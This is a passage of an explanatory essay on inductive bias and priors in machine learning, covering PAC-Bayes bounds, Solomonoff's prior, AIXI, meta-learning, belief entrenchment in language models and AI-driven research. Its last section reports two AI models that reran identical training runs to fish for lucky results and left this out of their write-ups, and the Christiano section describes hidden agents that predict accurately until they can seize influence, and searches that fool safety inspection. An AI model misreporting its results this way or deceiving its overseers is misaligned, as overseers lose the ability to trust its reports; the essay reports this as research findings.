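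The comparison with a prior can be exact for one common technique, which adds a penalty to the training error equal to a constant *c* times the sum of the squared weights. If the training error is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, the weights that minimise the total are the most probable ones given the data and a bell-curve prior centred on zero, with variance 1/(2*c*). An engineer who adjusts *c* to suit the data is fitting a hyperparameter of that prior, as in empirical Bayes.

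In other respects, training a network is less like Bayesian conditioning. Training normally returns one setting of the weights, with no measure of how uncertain it is. Conditioning gives the same result whatever order the data come in, but gradient descent may not. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, found that most of the variation in the final weights arises early in training. A network also usually goes through the same examples many times, and each pass changes its weights, whereas seeing the same data again doesn't change a Bayesian's beliefs. The repeated passes don't in themselves count the data twice, because they are steps towards completing a single calculation, but after too many of them a network can start to fit chance patterns in the data.

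Pretraining resembles ordinary updating more closely, because what the model learns from the first data becomes its starting point for the next. As with the coin, this is legitimate only if the next data are new. If the pretraining text contained a later test's questions and answers, a good score on that test is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new questions.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

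In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that would cover every pattern a computer could produce. Each hypothesis is a program for some fixed computer, called the reference machine, which must be able to imitate any other computer. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets the weight

2^(−ℓ(p))

which is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A program three bits shorter than another therefore has eight times its weight. The prior probability of a pattern is the total weight of all the programs that print it. Nobody can calculate this total exactly, since no general method can tell which programs will ever print anything, so real systems can only approximate it.

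The prior still depends on the choice of reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Any two reference machines can simulate each other with a translating program of some fixed length. If that length is 100 bits, their priors differ by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰. Enough data will overcome any fixed factor, but to overcome one of 2¹⁰⁰, the coin reasoner, whose odds on type A triple with each head, would need more than 60 heads in a row.

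Solomonoff came to see this dependence as useful, because the choice of machine lets a designer build in what they already know. In his later work on incremental learning, he proposed giving a system a series of problems and updating the machine as the system solved them, so that ideas that had proved useful would get shorter codes. If an idea that took 40 bits to write out gets a 5-bit name, each program that uses it once becomes 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) times as probable.

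When a learning system gives a short name to an idea that helped solve earlier problems, using that name on the next problem is learning from experience. If the system also uses the name to rescore its solutions to those earlier problems, as though the name had been there from the start, it counts the same evidence twice.

A bad choice of the universal Turing machine that defines the prior does more harm to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Marcus Hutter) describes AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that some universal priors make AIXI malfunction badly, and that the agent may never unlearn the bias.

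*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes three such priors. Under the "indifference prior", every action looks equally good for as long as the agent cares about the future. The reference machine contains an equally weighted program for every way of relabelling the agent's early actions, and averaging over these programs cancels any difference between the actions. The "Gödel prior" stops a computable version of AIXI from acting. The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI stick to any computable policy the designer chooses, provided the policy's expected rewards do not fall too close to zero.

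A dogmatic prior keeps an agent from learning by making experiments look too dangerous. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step from its routine and could get 1 per step by doing something else. If its prior gives a 60 per cent chance that any departure from the routine means getting no reward ever again, it expects only 0.4 per step from trying. It therefore never tries, and never gets the evidence that would correct its prior. An observer with the same prior would soon learn the truth by watching someone else depart from the routine.

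Leike and Hutter also considered a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. If the prior used for scoring differs from AIXI's own, AIXI can score close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score close to the maximum under some choice of machine. We therefore cannot use this measure to identify a good machine without first assuming one, which is Lewis's consumer-magazine problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration helps. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts for a while as if it were true, so it sometimes departs from its routine and observes the results.

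### Choosing a model by marginal likelihood

Designers often use data to choose among several candidate models. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains that the Bayesian way to compare inductive biases is by marginal likelihood, and that people commonly keep only the model that scores highest. The score balances fit against complexity because a flexible model has to spread its probability over many possible data sets.

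Lotfi (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argues that this score is a poor guide to how well a trained model will predict new data. The reason is visible if we write its logarithm as a sum of successive predictions:

log P(data) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

The early terms measure how well the model predicted when it had seen almost no data. A model that learns fast may therefore score lower than one that learns nothing, if its first predictions are much worse.

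For example, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 might show 18 heads in 20 tosses. One model fixes the chance of heads at 0.75. The other starts by treating every chance of heads as equally likely. The fixed model makes the data 1.4 times as probable, so it has the higher marginal likelihood. But after learning from the tosses, the flexible model gives the next head a probability of 0.86, which is much closer than 0.75 to the true value of 0.9.

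Lotfi shows that marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with performance on new data, which matters for automated searches over network designs. Using it to set hyperparameters can lead to underfitting as well as overfitting. Lotfi's partial remedy is a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later data given the earlier data. If each half of the coin's tosses contains nine heads, the flexible model makes the second half about 1.5 times as probable as the fixed model does, given the first half. The result depends on the split. The fixed model would score higher if both tails fell in the second half, but the flexible model scores higher when averaged over random splits.

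A defender of marginal likelihood can reply that it correctly measures which prior, held before any tosses, made the data more probable, and that odds of 1.4 to 1 are no reason to discard the other model. A full Bayesian would average the two. This reply defends the theory but not the common practice of keeping only the higher-scoring model. The conditional version is closer to what a designer wants to know, though a designer who tries hundreds of models on the same later data will eventually find one that fits by luck.

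### What a data-informed prior costs

PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory, quantifies the penalty for letting a prior depend on data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the theory's results guarantee, with high probability, that a system's error is below some figure. These results apply to a learner that picks a prediction rule at random from a distribution each time it predicts. The learner starts with a distribution π, the prior, and after seeing *n* independent examples ends with another, ρ, the posterior. Neither has to represent anyone's beliefs, and ρ need not come from Bayes' rule.

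Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, give a standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every possible ρ satisfies

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n / δ)] / n

The left side measures the gap between the error rate on the examples and the error rate on new cases. If the training error is zero and the true error is *p*, it equals −ln(1 − *p*), which is close to *p* when *p* is small. The term KL(ρ‖π) on the right measures how far the learner has moved from its prior. If ρ puts all its weight on one rule that had prior weight *w*, this term is ln(1/*w*), so it is larger for rules that had less prior weight.

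The prior must not depend on the examples used in the bound. Suppose a learner has a million independent rules, each wrong 2 per cent of the time. It tests them on 500 examples and picks one that made no mistakes. With equal prior weights and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the rule's true error is 4.0 per cent, which is valid. If the learner then goes back and gives that rule a prior weight of 1, the KL term vanishes and the bound falls to about 1.4 per cent, which is below the true error of 2 per cent.

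The bound would fail nearly every time, though it is supposed to fail at most once in twenty. Each rule has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of passing all 500 tests, so about 41 of the million rules will pass by luck. The learner has used the same examples twice, first to find a lucky rule and then to evaluate it as if it had chosen that rule beforehand.

This mistake can be built into a training method. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) analyses a method that adjusts the prior to fit the training data. The method can fit randomly assigned labels, where there is nothing to learn, so an ordinary bound does not apply to it.

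The simplest legitimate way to use the data, described in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), is to fix a list of priors in advance and accept a looser bound in exchange for choosing among them. With 100 priors, the learner can divide δ equally among them, which adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the numerator of the bound's fraction. Fitting the prior more closely to the data requires a longer list.

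### Splitting the data

Another method is to build the prior from one part of the data and calculate the bound from the rest. The posterior can still use all the data. In the example above, the learner could use 250 examples to build the prior, keeping only the rules that passed them all. About 6,400 rules would survive. If these get equal weight, the bound on a rule that also passes the other 250 examples is 5.9 per cent, which is worse than the original 4.0 per cent because *n* has halved. If most rules had been so bad that only ten survived the first half, the bound would be 3.4 per cent. Splitting the data improves the bound when the first part eliminates enough rules to offset the smaller *n*.

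Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a case where basing the prior on data is essential. With 100 training examples, even the best prior chosen by someone who knew the true source of the data but had not seen the sample gives a vacuous bound on the error rate, one above 100 per cent. A prior based on the first 24 examples lowers the bound to about 15 per cent. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, they obtained a bound of about 11 per cent, compared with the previous best of 46. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best networks they trained to minimise the bound had an error rate of about 20 per cent and a bound of about 23 per cent.

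Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, doubt that such results explain much. They observe that training only on the first part of the data and using the second part as an ordinary test usually gives nearly the same guarantee, which means that almost all the learning took place when the prior was formed.

They also prove that, for a wide class of bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how much prior weight lies on rules with each level of training error. One of their illustrations uses 500 training examples and a slightly different bound. The prior puts half its weight on a rule with no errors and half on a rule that is wrong half the time. The average error under this prior is 25 per cent, but the guaranteed limit on error after learning is 6.2 per cent. A prior entirely on a rule with 10 per cent error gives a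 worse limit of 15.5 per cent. A good guarantee therefore needs a prior with enough weight on good rules, and the theory does not explain why a network's prior would have enough weight on them.

Dziugaite and colleagues anticipated part of this. They agree that a test on held-out data only certifies that a network works, and they want a bound that captures the properties of the data and the training method that make it work. But if the prior already reflects those properties, the bound certifies that the network works without explaining why, which may be enough for a reasoner that only wants to revise its prior honestly.

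### Differential privacy and recursive priors

A learner can also use all its data for both purposes if the prior depends very little on any one example. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, borrow a definition from research on confidential data. A randomised method is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior chosen in this way reflects the source of the data more than the accidents of the sample. The bound becomes

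kl ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n / δ)] / n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ) / (2n))

where the last two terms are the charge for having looked. With 500 examples, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, they come to about 0.012. Including the slightly larger logarithm, a private prior is worth having only if it makes the chosen rule almost 670 times as probable as the original prior did. With ε = 1 the extra terms are about 0.57, and the bound cannot fall below 44 per cent even if the learner never moves from its prior. Dziugaite and Roy say that the best ε is often much less than one, and that methods this private can be hard to run.

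The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a further weakness of data splitting when a learner revises its prior repeatedly. Each time a posterior becomes the next prior, the bound no longer accounts for how much data went into it, so a prior based on ten examples is treated the same as one based on ten thousand.

Wu and colleagues stop the leak by dividing the posterior's error into two parts:

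error(ρ) = [error(ρ) − γ × error(π)] + γ × error(π)

Here π is a prior built from the first part of the data, and γ is a fraction such as one half. The learner bounds the term in square brackets using data that π has not seen. For the last term, it treats π as a posterior derived from an earlier, uninformed prior and bounds its error using all the data. The learner therefore uses the first part of the data both to build π and to estimate its error, but the bound includes a penalty for how far π moved from the earlier prior. The learner can repeat this for any number of stages.

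The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, each with 60,000 training images. The excess-error method in the table uses half the data to build both a prior and a single reference rule, then bounds how much worse the posterior is than that rule. All figures are percentages.

| Method | MNIST error | MNIST bound | Fashion error | Fashion bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
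| Uninformed prior | 33.5 | 45.7 | 38.4 | 46.4 |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| Prior from half, excess error | 15.1 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| Recursive, two stages | 13.9 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 40.4 |
| Recursive, eight stages | 9.7 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 24.2 |

Two stages gave a looser bound than the excess-error method, so the benefit depends on repeating the revision. In the eight-stage run on MNIST, the first revised prior used only 469 images and had a bound of 61.2 per cent. The learner then revised its prior repeatedly, and the bound on the final result was still valid.

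### Priors from other tasks

In meta-learning, a system learns its inductive bias from other tasks. It might train on thousands of small problems, each with a few examples, and adjust its starting weights so that a little training on any one of them works well. Those starting weights serve as the prior for a new problem. This is the same idea as estimating a prior from many similar groups, except that the estimate doesn't use data from the new problem.

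The two boxes of coins, with nine in ten of type A in the first and one in ten in the second, show the effect of using the same data twice. Suppose four coins come from the same unknown box, and the first three, tossed once each, all land heads. This raises the probability of the first box to 93 per cent, so the prior that the fourth coin is type A should be 0.84. If the fourth coin also lands heads, conditioning gives 0.941, the same as a full hierarchical calculation. A careless learner would set the prior using all four heads, then condition on the fourth again and get 0.954. The error is small here because the other three coins supply most of the evidence about the box.

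Meta-learning therefore avoids double counting if the data for the new task played no part in setting the prior. Designers can break this condition without noticing. If they try fifty ways of meta-learning and keep the one that scores best on the new task, the task's data have helped to choose the prior. Even without double counting, the prior may not suit the new task. Training on coins from one box can mislead a learner about coins from another, unless its model allows for a change of box.

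### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Pretraining on varied text is a kind of meta-learning, since the text contains examples of many tasks. A language model can then learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Some researchers have suggested that the model is in effect conditioning a prior it acquired in pretraining. If so, we could describe this as ordinary learning from a fixed prior.

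Evidence is mixed on whether language models update in a Bayesian way. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests. Gupta and colleagues found that models started with biased expectations about coins but updated in a roughly Bayesian way when given many tosses. However, Falck and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that learning from a prompt is Bayesian, and Qiu and colleagues found that models did not properly update their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation. Other studies found that the order of the examples in a prompt affects the answer, which would not happen if the model conditioned on them as independent examples.

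He and colleagues tested what happens when a model reasons at length. Their test uses the radical probabilist's equation, under which a reasoner expects no change in its probability on average. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. They fitted a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

If the direction of change is unpredictable, M should be about zero. A positive M means that a model that starts by favouring a claim tends to favour it even more afterwards. With M = 0.1, an answer that starts at 0.9 rises by 0.08 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1.

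The test covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all now several generations old. The models answered forecasting questions, judged disputed opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and read reviews of conference papers to decide whether each paper should be accepted. Some prompts encouraged critical thinking, some told the model to favour its first view, and some did neither. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported the claim.

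When a single model reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for disputed opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect could grow over a long chain of reasoning. Asking for critical thinking barely lowered the overall average, from 0.075 with no special prompt to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasts, none of the 18 values of M was distinguishable from zero.

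A positive M does not prove that a model breaks Bayes' rule, for reasons that Molavi's work on testing Bayesians from outside makes clear. The equation must hold under the reasoner's own expectations, but the test averages over the questions that researchers happened to ask. A cautious model might at first assign 0.6 to claims that are true 80 per cent of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 20 per cent of the time. If careful reasoning then moved these estimates to 0.8 and 0.2, M would be strongly positive even though the model's answers had improved.

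The accuracy of the forecasts is evidence against this innocent explanation. Setups with M further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. Step-by-step forecasts scored slightly better than 0.25, the score from always answering 0.5, when M was near zero, and worse than 0.25 when M was about 0.04. He et al. did not establish the same link for paper reviews, and disputed opinions have no true answer to check against. Random mistakes in judging the initial belief cannot explain the positive values of M either. They would push M down, because an initial figure that is too high makes the later change look too low.

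This kind of reasoning resembles counting the same evidence twice. The model receives no new evidence between its first answer and its last, yet its first answer often increases its confidence. He et al. left two cases for later work: models that look up new evidence as they reason, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

### Learning a human prior

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a poor prior is a safety problem as well as a practical one. When people can't check a system's answers to some questions, the system generalises to those questions by its own inductive bias, and nobody can correct the result. Christiano worried that this would put helpful systems at a disadvantage, because they have to answer hard questions that matter to people, while a system with a simple goal of its own might never need to.

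He did not think Solomonoff's prior would solve the problem. Some short programs might simulate whole worlds containing intelligent agents, and those agents could have better priors than Solomonoff's. If they worked out that someone was using their program to make predictions, they could predict accurately until they had a chance to influence something they cared about.

Christiano's alternative was to have the machine find a hypothesis that scores well by *human* judgment. Say that every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow. A network might learn that snow means husky, and fail on a husky in a garden. "Huskies are the dogs that look like wolves" fits the labels equally well, and people find it far more plausible. In Christiano's method, the machine searches for a written description *z* that maximises

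log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where *xᵢ* is a photograph and *yᵢ* its label. People supply both probabilities. They judge how plausible *z* is in itself, and how likely each label is if *z* is true. This is Bayes' rule with a human prior, used to pick out the single best hypothesis. A network then learns to imitate the predictions that people make about new photographs when they have *z* to help them.

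A follow-up post, recorded as a podcast by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, calls this imitative generalisation and sets out its open questions. A description of everything a large network knows would be far too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggested that another AI system could hold the description and answer questions about it, but people would then have to trust that system. The search could also find a *z* that seems plausible to people but isn't true. Tools for inspecting the learned prior might not help, because a search that rewards looking safe could defeat them too.

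The method can also count the same evidence twice. People have to judge how plausible *z* is without considering how well it fits the labels, since the second term already measures that. This is hard for anyone who has just seen a description explain ten thousand photographs. One precaution would be to ask people who have not seen the labels to rate the descriptions.

### Can AI choose its own inductive bias yet?

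A new training method changes what a system learns from the same data, so inventing one is a way of choosing an inductive bias. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI can do this by itself. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each had to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong method recently invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen this method before.

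On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Its method made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15 per cent after accounting for that. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. The best of ten identical runs will beat their average by about one and a half standard deviations, even if the method being tested does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. This is the same mistake as choosing a rule that fit the data by luck and ignoring how many rules there were to choose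 from.

Newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had probably seen the human method in training and rebuilt part of it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments, so knowing about a good inductive bias was not enough to make it work.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports more success on a narrower task. It gives a model a fixed research problem and measures how well the model designs experiments and learns from the results, while a separate program does the coding. Across eight problems, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts, who used 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The leading models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though their final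 scores show no such acceleration.

The two tests are compatible, because TasteVal supplies the problem and the coding, while Epoch AI's models also had to find an idea and carry it through. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also identifies creativity and judgment as the main things agents lack in open-ended work. AI can already do much of the work of comparing inductive biases once someone has set the problem. Epoch AI's researchers still had to check every claimed improvement themselves and remove the part that came from rerunning the same experiment.
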